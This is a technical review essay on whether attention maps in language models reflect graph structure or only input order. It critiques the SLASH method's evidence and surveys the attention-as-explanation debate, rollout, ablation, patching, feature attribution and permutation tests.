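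The method had mixed effects on Graph-SST2, where the model judges the sentiment of a sentence given as a grammatical tree. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.638 to 0.583, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.513 to 0.613. Liu and colleagues explain Llama's drop by noting that sentiment depends on the words and not on the tree, so strengthening structure can do harm. That doesn't explain Qwen's ten-point gain.

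### What the target matrix leaves out

In the list "(0,1) (0,3) (2,3)", node 3 is the only link between the two groups. To infer that nodes 1 and 2 are connected, a model has to combine "(0,3)" with "(2,3)". The target matrix is zero in every cell between these two edges, so a head that relates them gets a lower score.

Replacing "(2,3)" with "(2,4)" disconnects the graph but leaves the target matrix unchanged. The matrix depends only on how many tokens each source node's edges take up, not on where the edges lead. A perfect match would therefore show only that the head groups edges by source, not that it rebuilds the graph.

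The groups are also contiguous by design, so a head that attends to recent tokens will match much of the target. In a prompt with ten groups of three edges and five tokens per edge, including punctuation, a head that always attends evenly to itself and the seven tokens before it fills about as many cells as the target does. It fills 77% of the target cells and only 2.5% of those outside, for a score of about 0.75 out of 1, without using the tokens' content. The researchers report no such positional baseline.

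To produce an exact sawtooth, the head would also have to stop attending to the old group as soon as a new one begins, so it would need to detect that the source node has changed. It could do this by matching the repeated source number, much as an induction head matches repeated tokens. This would be evidence of content matching, but the head still wouldn't need to represent paths through the graph.

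Liu and colleagues also show a table of node links that they derived from attention. But the two nodes in each edge are always in the same group and nearly side by side, so attention to recent tokens would recover many of those links too.

### Diagonals and ungrouped edges

Their selection method rules out heads that attend mainly along a thin main diagonal, but not heads that attend to a broad band beside it. A direct comparison of weights could give a thin-diagonal head a high score, because most of its weight falls inside the target's triangles. The researchers count filled cells instead, which gives such a head a low score because the diagonal covers only 15 of the 120 target cells in a 15-token group. When they selected heads by direct comparison, Qwen3-8B reached only 0.413 on the cycle task, compared with 0.905 when they counted cells.

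A second reply is that the gains persist when the edges are not grouped:

| Model | Edges | Cycle | Bipartite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grouped | 0.663 → 0.680 | 0.293 → 0.630 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not grouped | 0.565 → 0.668 | 0.243 → 0.548 |
| Qwen3-8B | Grouped | 0.380 → 0.898 | 0.190 → 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | Not grouped | 0.315 → 0.843 | 0.175 → 0.593 |

The researchers conclude that the selected heads are fundamental to structural reasoning and don't merely detect the grouping. The table shows that the method works without grouped input, but the rule enlarges every weight outside the sink, so it could help no matter what those heads attend to. If the heads follow source nodes, the triangles should break up into scattered cells when the edges are scattered. A reordering test could check this directly.

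### Which heads and layers account for the gains

If the gains come from strengthening the sawtooth, applying the rule to the sawtooth heads alone should produce much of the effect. The results below include this test and several other ways of choosing where to apply the rule.

| Where the rule applies | Llama-3.1-8B, cycle | Llama-3.1-8B, bipartite | Qwen3-8B, cycle | Qwen3-8B, bipartite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
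| Nowhere | 0.660 | 0.235 | 0.395 | 0.177 |
| Selected heads only | 0.670 | 0.325 | 0.143 | 0.098 |
| All heads in the selected layers | 0.680 | 0.547 | 0.905 | 0.570 |
| Layers chosen by entropy only | 0.640 | 0.288 | 0.410 | 0.175 |
| Layers chosen by match with the target only | 0.678 | 0.480 | 0.918 | 0.603 |
| All layers | 0.675 | 0.008 | 0.810 | 0.638 |

Strengthening only the selected heads cut Qwen3-8B's cycle score by almost two thirds. The score more than doubled only when the rule also covered the other heads in the same layers, which had not matched the target. Liu and colleagues think that changing only some heads in a layer disrupts how they work with the others. Another possibility is that the gain comes from weakening sinks in general and depends little on the sawtooth.

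Choosing layers does matter, since applying the rule to every layer nearly eliminated correct answers on Llama's bipartite task. But in four of the 15 comparisons across three models and five tasks, treating all layers did as well as the full method or better. The researchers report no control with randomly chosen layers, so it isn't clear whether the match with the target picks out layers that process graphs or just layers where sinks can be weakened without harm.

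With SLASH in place, removing all attention to tokens outside the group and the sink raised Llama's cycle score slightly, from 0.680 to 0.686, but lowered Qwen's from 0.905 to 0.838. Some of Qwen's improvement therefore depended on attention that counts as noise under the theory.

### Accuracies that a constant answer would produce

Liu and colleagues also tested molecules, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. The model answers yes or no to questions such as whether a molecule blocks HIV replication. Several accuracies recur across different models, both here and on the graph problems:

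| Task | Accuracy | Models with exactly this score |
|---|---|---|
| BBBP: crosses from blood into the brain? | 0.430 | Llama-3.1-8B before SLASH; Qwen3-8B after; Qwen3-14B and MolecularGPT before and after |
| HIV: blocks replication? | 0.932 | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, before and after |
| HIV: blocks replication? | 0.068 | MolecularGPT before and after |
| ClinTox: toxic in clinical trials? | 0.875 | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, before and after |
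| Subgraph: contains a given smaller graph? | 0.588 | Qwen3-8B after; Qwen3-14B before and after |

One would expect these scores if each model gave every molecule or graph the same answer. The two HIV scores add up to one, as they would if MolecularGPT always gave one answer and the other models always gave the opposite one. On BBBP, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.570 with the rule in all layers, which also adds up to one with 0.430. Without the individual answers this is an inference, but independent judgements would rarely produce so many exact matches.

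A model that always gives the same answer can also score well. *ChemAmp* (2025), which uses the same collection of molecule tasks, describes HIV, ClinTox and Tox21 as unbalanced, meaning that one answer is right far more often than the other. Qwen3-4B rose from 0.113 to 0.935 on HIV, almost exactly the score it would get by always giving the more common answer. Switching from one default answer to the other could produce nearly all of that gain, and choosing γ by accuracy on each task would favour such a switch.

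The graph problems show similar signs. Chen, Tang and Li trained three models to give answers without reasoning, and all three scored 73.75% on the cycle task. They noted that such results might come from guessing. The model built on Mistral-7B scored 41.25% on the subgraph task. That score and the 0.588 in the table add up to 1 after rounding. The same model scored 31.75% on finding whether a path visits every node once, and Qwen3-8B with SLASH got the same score, which rounds to 0.318.

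If giving the same answer every time scores 73.75% on the cycle task, Qwen3-14B's 0.740 after SLASH is about the same, and Llama-3.1-8B's 0.680 is worse. Qwen3-8B's 0.905 is far higher, so this model must have used something about the graphs. But better use of links may not explain all of its 51-point gain. Before SLASH, it scored 0.003 on both HIV and Tox21. Even always giving the less common label would score 0.068 on HIV, so the model probably gave almost no usable answers. SLASH may have helped partly by getting it to reply in the expected form.

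### Links between distant parts of a prompt

Even if some heads follow links, distance in the prompt can weaken them. Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, estimated how much of a score RoPE preserves when two matching tokens are δ places apart:

```
share preserved ≈ 1 − (ln δ + 0.577) / ln b
```

Here b is RoPE's base. With b = 10,000, the share is about 0.44 at a distance of 100 tokens and 0.19 at 1,000. The formula assumes all rotary frequencies contribute equally to the match, so it describes an average tendency. A head that relies on slow frequencies would lose less.

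Reordering the prompt can shorten the distances between linked nodes but not remove them. If a node has ten neighbours, at least one of them will be five or more places away in any order. A graph's bandwidth is the longest gap between linked nodes when the nodes are ordered to make that gap as small as possible. The gap in tokens also grows with the length of each node's text.

Loveland and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for the most common label among a node's neighbours, with every label and neighbour list in the prompt. In the layer they examined, neighbours further away ranked lower in attention, and the decline was steeper when the model answered wrongly. This is a correlation, but they also changed attention directly with a method called GaLA, which adds a bonus to the attention score between tokens of different nodes, inversely proportional to the number of links separating the nodes.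 On graphs taken from Cora, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 69.3% to 87.9% for Ministral-3B. On ordinary node classification, the gains were at most 5.0 points.

SLASH strengthens the model's existing attention, whereas GaLA supplies the correct links from outside the model. The gains from GaLA suggest that attention in these models did not fully capture the links.

Placing related items near each other in the text seems to help for the same reason. *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference* (2026) reports that small models did consistently better when the prompt listed each node's neighbours together than when it listed separate edges, and the gap widened for larger graphs. Grouping the edges also raised Llama-3.1-8B's cycle score from 0.565 to 0.663 without SLASH. Because grouping also makes the task easier, it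 is not a neutral way to reveal a hidden pattern.

### Attention in trained graph transformers

Transformers can also work on graphs without any text. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which each token is a node, and found that attention rarely matched the graph. They tested models with one or two layers and one or two heads per layer on seven datasets of papers, Wikipedia articles and university web pages.

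To get one map per model, the researchers averaged the heads in each layer and multiplied the layers' matrices. If node i attends to node j in the second layer and j attends to node k in the first, the product includes the indirect flow from k to i. They then kept the largest entries, about as many as the graph has links, and compared these with the adjacency matrix using the F1 score.

| Dataset | F1, unbiased attention | F1, attention biased towards nearby nodes |
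|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.1–0.4% | 37–62% |
| Squirrel | 0.1–0.5% | 49–86% |
| Texas | 0.6–3.7% | 45–58% |

Placing the same number of links at random would score about 0.1% on Cora, 0.8% on Squirrel and 1.0% on Texas, so the unbiased models scored only slightly above chance, or below it. Their maps had vertical lines at a few nodes that received attention from all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the models classify nodes by comparing them with these "reference nodes".

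Models that recovered the graph poorly were not always less accurate. With one layer and one head, the unbiased model had an accuracy of 0.69 on Cora, against 0.85 for the biased model, but on the Wisconsin web pages it had 0.81, against 0.80. The biased model's higher F1 is partly a result of its design, because its attention scores include the same kind of bonus for nearby nodes as GaLA.

These results don't contradict the sawtooth, because the models received different inputs. In the formula for the unbiased model, attention depends only on each node's features, such as the words on a page, so the model could match the graph only by inferring links from those features. A graph prompt lists every edge, so the model can copy the links. El and colleagues also averaged over all heads, which can hide a specialised one, whereas Liu and colleagues searched for the heads that best fit their target.

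When the input includes the edges, a graph transformer can learn to use them. In *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, Shin, Jeong and Han (2026) trained a model on sequences of node and edge tokens. When they changed its internal activations on shortest-path problems, the results suggested that early heads assemble the links and one middle-layer head then selects something like a search tree. The heads specialised more clearly when training shuffled the order of the nodes, so that the model could not rely on fixed positions. Language models are rarely trained this way, so their training does less to make heads separate a graph's links from the order in which a prompt lists them.

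## The view that attention weights alone cannot show what a model uses

Shin and colleagues found the search tree in their graph transformer by changing its activations rather than reading its attention maps. Many researchers consider this kind of test essential because an attention map shows how much weight each token receives, but not what information is passed along or whether later layers use it. On this view, a stripe that matches a graph or token order is only a starting point for finding out what the model uses.

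### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument began in 2019 with models simpler than transformers. In these models, a recurrent network read the text word by word, keeping a running summary, and produced a vector for each word. A single attention layer then gave each vector a weight, and the weighted average determined the answer. Researchers often presented the words with the largest weights as the reason for the answer.

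Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two things that should hold if attention weights show what a model uses. The first was that attention should agree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word) and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, a recurrent network's attention scored about 0.37 against gradients and 0.30 against deletion. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the score against gradients rose to about 0.65. The recurrent network had probably spread each word's information over other positions, so the weight on a position didn't measure the importance of that word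 alone.

"Attention is not Explanation" also tested the expectation that different attention weights would give different outputs. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained model fixed and shuffled the weights for each text 100 times. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01. Shuffling often changed the output little, and the search often found such weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", yet the output was the same. Medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words were decisive and moving attention away from them changed the output.

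Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the model chose a different class. Removing the most attended item usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in their main models, neither removal changed the decision for 84 to 90% of documents. They then removed items one after another until the decision changed, ranking them by either gradient or attention. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing between words is part of the problem.

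In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen the weights freely and separately for each text, although in a real model one trained layer has to produce them all. The film reviews average 179 words and the answer is only yes or no, so it is unsurprising that many weighted averages give the same result.

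"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposes four tests. In one, making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score by less than a point on two sets of news articles, so those tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. Another test trains the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less striking.

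For the third test, they trained a whole second model to give the same answers as the first with different weights. This worked, though such weights were harder to find than the search for individual texts had suggested. Finally, they gave several sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and measured its F1 score:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
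|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, while the alternative weights did worse than equal weights on two of them. So the original weights contain information about which words matter.

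Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply accepted much of the case against attention. They were convinced by the evidence that attention weights agree only weakly with gradient and deletion measures, and they confirmed that a model can reach the same answers with different weights. They concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation of an answer, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the only faithful one. How easily alternative weights can be found also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training a second model in this way failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

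### Large weights on short vectors

Transformers add technical reasons for caution. One is that a head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of what each token adds to the output:

```
contribution of token j:  αᵢⱼ · ‖f(xⱼ)‖
```

Here f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to a separator token whose transformed vector has length 0.5, and 0.3 to "dog", whose transformed vector has length 4. The weighted vectors then have lengths 0.35 and 1.2, so the separator gets 70% of the attention but accounts for only 23% of the sum of these lengths.

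Across BERT's heads, the rank correlation between the attention weight on a separator token and the length of its vector was −0.69, so large weights tend to fall on short vectors, much as they do at sinks with near-zero value vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. A diagonal through ordinary words is therefore less likely than a vertical line at a separator to overstate how much the tokens contribute.

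Equally bright cells on a diagonal can contribute different amounts because the vectors that the attention weights multiply differ in length. In an average head, the standard deviation of these lengths was 22% of their mean, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Common words tended to have shorter vectors but did not receive noticeably less attention, so a cell at "the" may add less than an equally bright cell at a rare word.

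Including vector lengths can also make known links between words easier to detect. Kobayashi and colleagues used a translation model's attention to match German words with their English counterparts. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8 with weights alone and 25.0 with vector lengths included. But length ignores direction, so it doesn't show when two large contributions point opposite ways and cancel in the sum.

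### Different weights with the same output

Several sets of weights can also produce exactly the same output. Take a head whose value vectors are single numbers, and three tokens with the values 1, 2 and 3:

| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.02 + 1.92 + 0.06 = 2 |
| 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0.49 + 0.04 + 1.47 = 2 |

If the middle token is the one attending, the first set puts a bright cell on the main diagonal and the second leaves that cell almost dark, but the rest of the model receives the same number from both.

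Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can produce the same output whenever a sequence is long enough. For n tokens and d-dimensional value vectors, the weights in a row of the attention map can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without affecting the output, while staying positive and summing to one. A BERT head has 64-dimensional value vectors, so with 128 tokens there are at least 63 such directions.

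They proposed removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, this removed the peak at separator tokens in the middle layers. But effective attention can be hard to interpret because its values can be negative and need not sum to one. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), and the largest value is at a token that received only 0.02 in the first set. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights in each row positive and summing to one.

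The proof doesn't show that a head could produce the alternative weights. A head has to compute its weights from queries and keys, and *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the size of the key vectors therefore matters too.

Length also limits how far the proof applies to diagonals. Under a causal mask, only the tokens visible to a given row count towards n. Heads in Llama-2-7B have 128-number value vectors, so many rows in Guan and colleagues' prompts, which have 73 node tokens and a short question, are probably too short for the proof to apply. Most rows in Cheng and colleagues' 6,000-token prompts are far longer than the proof requires. But if two tokens have identical value vectors, as padding tokens might, then weight can move between them without changing the output, whatever the row's length.

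### Tokens that already contain other tokens

After the first layer, the labels on a map are only partly accurate, because each vector already combines information from several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. They average the heads in each layer, then give equal weight to the attention map and to the token's own vector, which the layer carries forward. Multiplying the resulting matrices adds up all the paths between two tokens:

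```
one layer:   A = 0.5 · (attention map) + 0.5 · (identity matrix)
two layers:  rollout = A₂ · A₁
```

Suppose every token in "The old dog chased a cat" attends only to its predecessor in both layers. The row for "chased" then looks like this:

| | The | old | dog | chased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rollout over two layers | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The second-layer map shows only "dog", but rollout assigns a quarter of the weight to "old", because information from "old" reached "dog" in the first layer. In a longer text with 12 such layers, the token six positions back would get the largest share, 0.23. Rollout would turn a sharp line at offset 1 in every layer into a broad band, which helps explain why *Telling BERT's full story* found that diagonals fade when traced to the input.

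Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the prediction. In the first layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model built on DistilBERT, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and the last-layer correlations were weak, at 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

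Rollout is still an estimate based on attention weights, and it ignores value vectors and feed-forward blocks. Abnar and Zuidema warn that under a causal mask it favours early tokens unless researchers correct for the number of tokens each row covers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the model's vectors change. El and colleagues' method for graph transformers, which also averages attention across heads and multiplies it across layers, has similar limits.

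The token labels on an attention map remain meaningful even after layers mix information across positions. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each token in BERT contributes to the vector at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last layer, the original token was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions, and a linear map could recover it at 93% of positions.

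### Replacing attention with constant maps

If a diagonal depends only on position, a model should work almost as well when the diagonal is fixed. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, older models that read in both directions. For each head, they averaged the attention maps over many texts and used that average for every input. They left the model's other weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors for each of six tasks.

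Replacing every map lowered performance by 8% on average. Replacing half of them caused little or no loss when the researchers chose the heads that a training procedure had found to depend least on the input. For the base version of RoBERTa, they also compared the averaged maps with simpler replacements. The table shows scores for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, judging its sentiment and finding names in text.

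| Attention map | Grammaticality | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Average over texts | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Fixed band along the diagonal | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Main diagonal only | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| All zeros | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Constant maps were nearly enough for finding names, but a map with only the main diagonal did no better than removing attention. The fixed band, which lets neighbouring words exchange information, recovered much of the loss. Off-diagonal attention can therefore help even when it is the same for every text. The averaged maps reduced the grammaticality score by about a third. Hassid and colleagues put the largest drop at 20%, which fits this result only if they meant percentage points.

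About 90% of the averaged maps showed a diagonal pattern, with each token attending mostly to itself or its neighbours. Some of the heads that produced these maps may still use content. Most grammatical links are short, so averaging could blur even the map of a head that tracks grammar into a band near the diagonal.

The results may not hold for current models, because models that originally performed better lost more when given constant maps. All three base models also lost more on predicting hidden words, the task they were trained on, than on the other tasks. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialisation during training, but predicting an exact word may just require more attention to content.

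### Ablation, patching and blocked edges

Comparing attention maps between successes and failures is not enough to find what a model uses. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a model is told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, attention to the forbidden word averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads could still differ, but the averages don't explain why the model failed.

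Researchers can test what a model uses by changing part of its computation and observing the effect. Ablating a whole head, as in the tests of induction heads, is the coarsest such intervention because it doesn't show which part of the head's attention map mattered. If a head attends partly to the previous token and partly to a sink, ablating it removes both patterns at once.

The choice of replacement also affects the result. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, while replacing its attention map with a constant one removes only its response to the particular input. In the table above, the score for finding names was 0.57 with zeros and 0.89 with averaged maps. Most of what this task needs is a fixed pattern, so testing only with zeros would overstate how much it depends on attention.

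Activation patching compares two prompts. Suppose a model continues "the key to the cabinets" with "is" and "the keys to the cabinets" with "are". A researcher records a head's output at the last word of the plural prompt and inserts it at the same position while the model processes the singular prompt. If "are" becomes more likely, the head's output carries information about grammatical number. Because the inserted vector comes from a real prompt, it is more likely than a vector of zeros to resemble what later layers received in training.

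Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. A head that always attends to the previous token has the same attention map for both, so patching the map alone would change nothing, even if the model could not work without that head. A researcher has to alter the resulting off-diagonal line directly, or change the order of the input, to test whether the model uses it.

Blocking an edge is more precise, because it stops one token from attending to another while leaving the rest of the head in place. There are two ways to do it, and they can give very different outputs. The example below uses the scores and value vectors from "The old dog chased a cat" and blocks attention from "chased" to "dog":

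| Method | The | old | dog | chased | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.10 | (3.1, 0.3) |
| Mask the score before softmax | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.42 | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Set the weight to zero after softmax | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.10 | (0.0, 0.3) |

Masking the score makes the other weights about four times as large, so a change in the answer could come from losing "dog" or from the extra attention to the other words. Setting the weight to zero avoids this but leaves a row that sums to 0.24, which softmax attention never produces in training. Serrano and Smith rescaled their weights to avoid such rows. SLASH's change to the sink has a similar trade-off, because the attention it removes goes to all the other tokens.

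Other heads can also hide the effect of an intervention by compensating for it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter roughly 3 to 10% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to stop it repeating a name (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a head in a later layer starts to do so. When they held the attention of the unaltered heads fixed, they had to alter fewer than half as many. So even if ablating a head doesn't change the answer, the model may normally use that head.

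### Tracing why a head attends

Researchers have recently tried to explain the attention score itself. They start with features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as "first name". They usually find these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) applied this method to the outputs of attention layers and could distinguish induction heads that match a long stretch of earlier text from those that match a short one.

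In *Progress on Attention*, an April 2025 update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported that features of this kind often spread across several heads. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could use any mixture of the layer's attention maps. When they limited each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also found evidence that features span layers. A faint diagonal in one map may therefore be part of a pattern that several heads share. For the researchers, the biggest open question at the time was why models attend where they do.

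In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues offered a partial answer. Because a score is a product of a query and a key, they could split it into one term for each pair of features:

```
score(i, j) = Σ (effect of feature a at token i paired with feature b at token j)
```

The sum also includes terms for fixed biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Given a passage about Aunt Sally that ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution suggested that the heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers then weakened the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their keys. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

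The method also estimates how much each head contributes to the link between two features. It multiplies the attention weight by the strengths of both features and by the effect of the value and output matrices, so the weight is only one of several factors. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem. It splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts and traces high scores to matches within them.

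Tracing can show that one head produces the same attention pattern for different reasons. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses a visualisation tool to identify an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviours. The head attends from the second half of a year to the first ("776" to "1"), from the end of a long word to its beginning ("ability" to "interpret"), and from one line break to an earlier one. In both the year and word examples, the bright cell is on the sub-diagonal at offset 1, and the map alone does not show that the causes differ.

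Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the other African countries instead, the median attention was 0.27. The head seems to respond to a mismatch between countries, a structural link that readers cannot see from the words at the two positions.

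These methods are better at explaining content than position. Kamath and colleagues note that RoPE adds information to the score that is not in the token vectors, and they left its effect on their induction example for later work. Splitting up one score also doesn't explain why that token received more attention than the others in the row, since softmax depends on all the scores in the row. For slash-dominant heads with nearly constant queries and keys, most of the score would presumably come from components that all tokens share. Attribution would then need to track how the contribution of those components changes with distance, instead of looking for a link between two particular words.

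## Tests that separate input order from real links

One test is to write the same graph in a new order and give it to the same model. If a head attends by position, its large weights stay in the same cells of the attention map, whichever nodes now occupy them, but if it attends by link, the large weights move with the nodes.

### Two predictions for a reordered graph

Let S be the attention map for the first order, with one row and one column per node, and S′ the map for the new order. A permutation matrix P records the change. Each of its rows stands for a new position and contains a single one, in the column of the node's old position. The two predictions are

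```
positional attention:   S′ = S
structural attention:   S′ = P S Pᵀ
```

Multiplying by P on the left reorders the rows, and multiplying by its transpose Pᵀ on the right reorders the columns. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression to describe graph neural networks. Reordering the adjacency matrix this way reorders such a network's outputs for the nodes and leaves its output for the whole graph unchanged, but a language model is not guaranteed to do either.

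A graph has the links A–B, B–C and C–D. In the order A, B, C, D, every linked pair is adjacent. Reordering the nodes to B, D, A, C separates every linked pair. In the maps, a 1 marks a large attention weight.

```
P            original order   new order,        new order,
             (both heads)     positional head   structural head
. 1 . .      A  . . . .       B  . . . .        B  . . . .
. . . 1      B  1 . . .       D  1 . . .        D  . . . .
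1 . . .      C  . 1 . .       A  . 1 . .        A  1 . . .
. . 1 .      D  . . 1 .       C  . . 1 .        C  1 1 . .
```

The two heads' maps show the same line at offset 1 in the original order, but they share no bright cells in the new order.

Under a causal mask, B attends to A in the original order, but A has to attend to B in the new order because B comes first. The structural formula therefore holds only after adding each map to its mirror image across the main diagonal.

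Real heads will match neither formula exactly, because distance can weaken attention even between linked nodes. A more robust test averages the maps from many random orders in two ways. Averaging cell by cell keeps positional lines sharp and blurs structural ones, while restoring the original node order before averaging does the opposite. The swap scores of Urrutia and colleagues apply the same idea to two positions at a time.

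When the graph is written as a list, only a change of order can distinguish heads that follow input order from heads that follow real links. Herbst and colleagues distinguish changes to the node names, to the form and order of the list, and to the syntax. Renaming node 3 as node 7 doesn't move any tokens, so both kinds of head should keep the same attention maps.

The sawtooth pattern needs this kind of test. *SLASH the Sink* calls the grouping of edges by source node the "spatial basis" that makes the pattern observable. In the ungrouped list "(0,1) (2,3) (0,3)", a head that follows source nodes should attend from the last edge to "(0,1)", while a head that favours recent tokens should attend mostly to "(2,3)".

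Several studies have reordered graphs, but they measured the models' answers instead of their attention. Herbst and colleagues gave six models 49 kinds of graph problem under ten random relabellings, re-sorting the edges each time. Relabelling reduced accuracy more for G1, a model trained on graph problems, than for Qwen, the model it was built from. In one matching task, the correct solution in the original data always divided the nodes into a run of low numbers and a run of high ones. G1 could learn this pattern instead of the graph, and relabelling removed it. G1's numerical answers still varied less between relabellings than Qwen's, which the researchers attribute mainly to better reasoning.

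Input order also affects how hard a problem is, so a drop in accuracy after reordering doesn't show that a model relied on position. According to *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024), a language model judged whether nodes were connected with 89.4% accuracy when the edges followed a breadth-first search and 78.4% when they were in random order. For detecting cycles, accuracy was 72.7% and 64.5%. Herbst and colleagues point out that a sorted list of neighbours keeps each neighbourhood together, whereas with shuffled edges a model has to search the whole list for each node. A fair test therefore compares random orders with one another.

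A model that ignores node order by design can serve as a control. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) describes one in which every node token can attend to every other and the attention scores do not depend on a node's position in the prompt. The paper proves that reordering the nodes only reorders their outputs. If a line appeared between node tokens in this model's attention map, node order could not have caused it.

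### Where the links fall in a 73-node prompt

Before interpreting a diagonal in a graph prompt's attention map, a researcher can calculate where the true links would lie. For the samples in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, the researcher can number the positions from 0 and label each child as child c of parent p, where c and p each run from 1 to 8.

In the level order that Chen and colleagues use, a small example with dots for padding reads `A  B C D  A G ·  A · ·  A E F`. In the nested layout, each parent comes directly before its own children. The positions are

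```
level order:   parent at p          child at 8p + c        distance 7p + c
nested:        parent at 9p − 8     child at 9p − 8 + c    distance c
```

In level order, a child sits 8 to 64 positions from its parent. The links form a staircase within the first nine columns, dropping eight rows per column. In the nested layout, they form eight short vertical bars beside the main diagonal, plus a few cells in the centre's column.

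Neither arrangement is a diagonal line, but both layouts repeat at regular intervals. A head with a preference for one distance, or for tokens in the same place within a group, could therefore draw a line that looks structural:

| | Level order | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Child to parent | 8 to 64 places | 1 to 8 places |
| First-order node to centre | 1 to 8 places | 1 to 64 places |
| Same-ranked children of neighbouring parents | 8 places | 9 places |
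| Cells on the line at that offset | 65 | 64 |
| Tree links among those cells | 2 | 0 |

When nodes are listed in level order, 56 of the 65 cells at offset 8 pair a child of one parent with the same-ranked child of the next, such as third with third. The resulting diagonal line could be mistaken for a finding about the graph, although almost none of its cells correspond to links.

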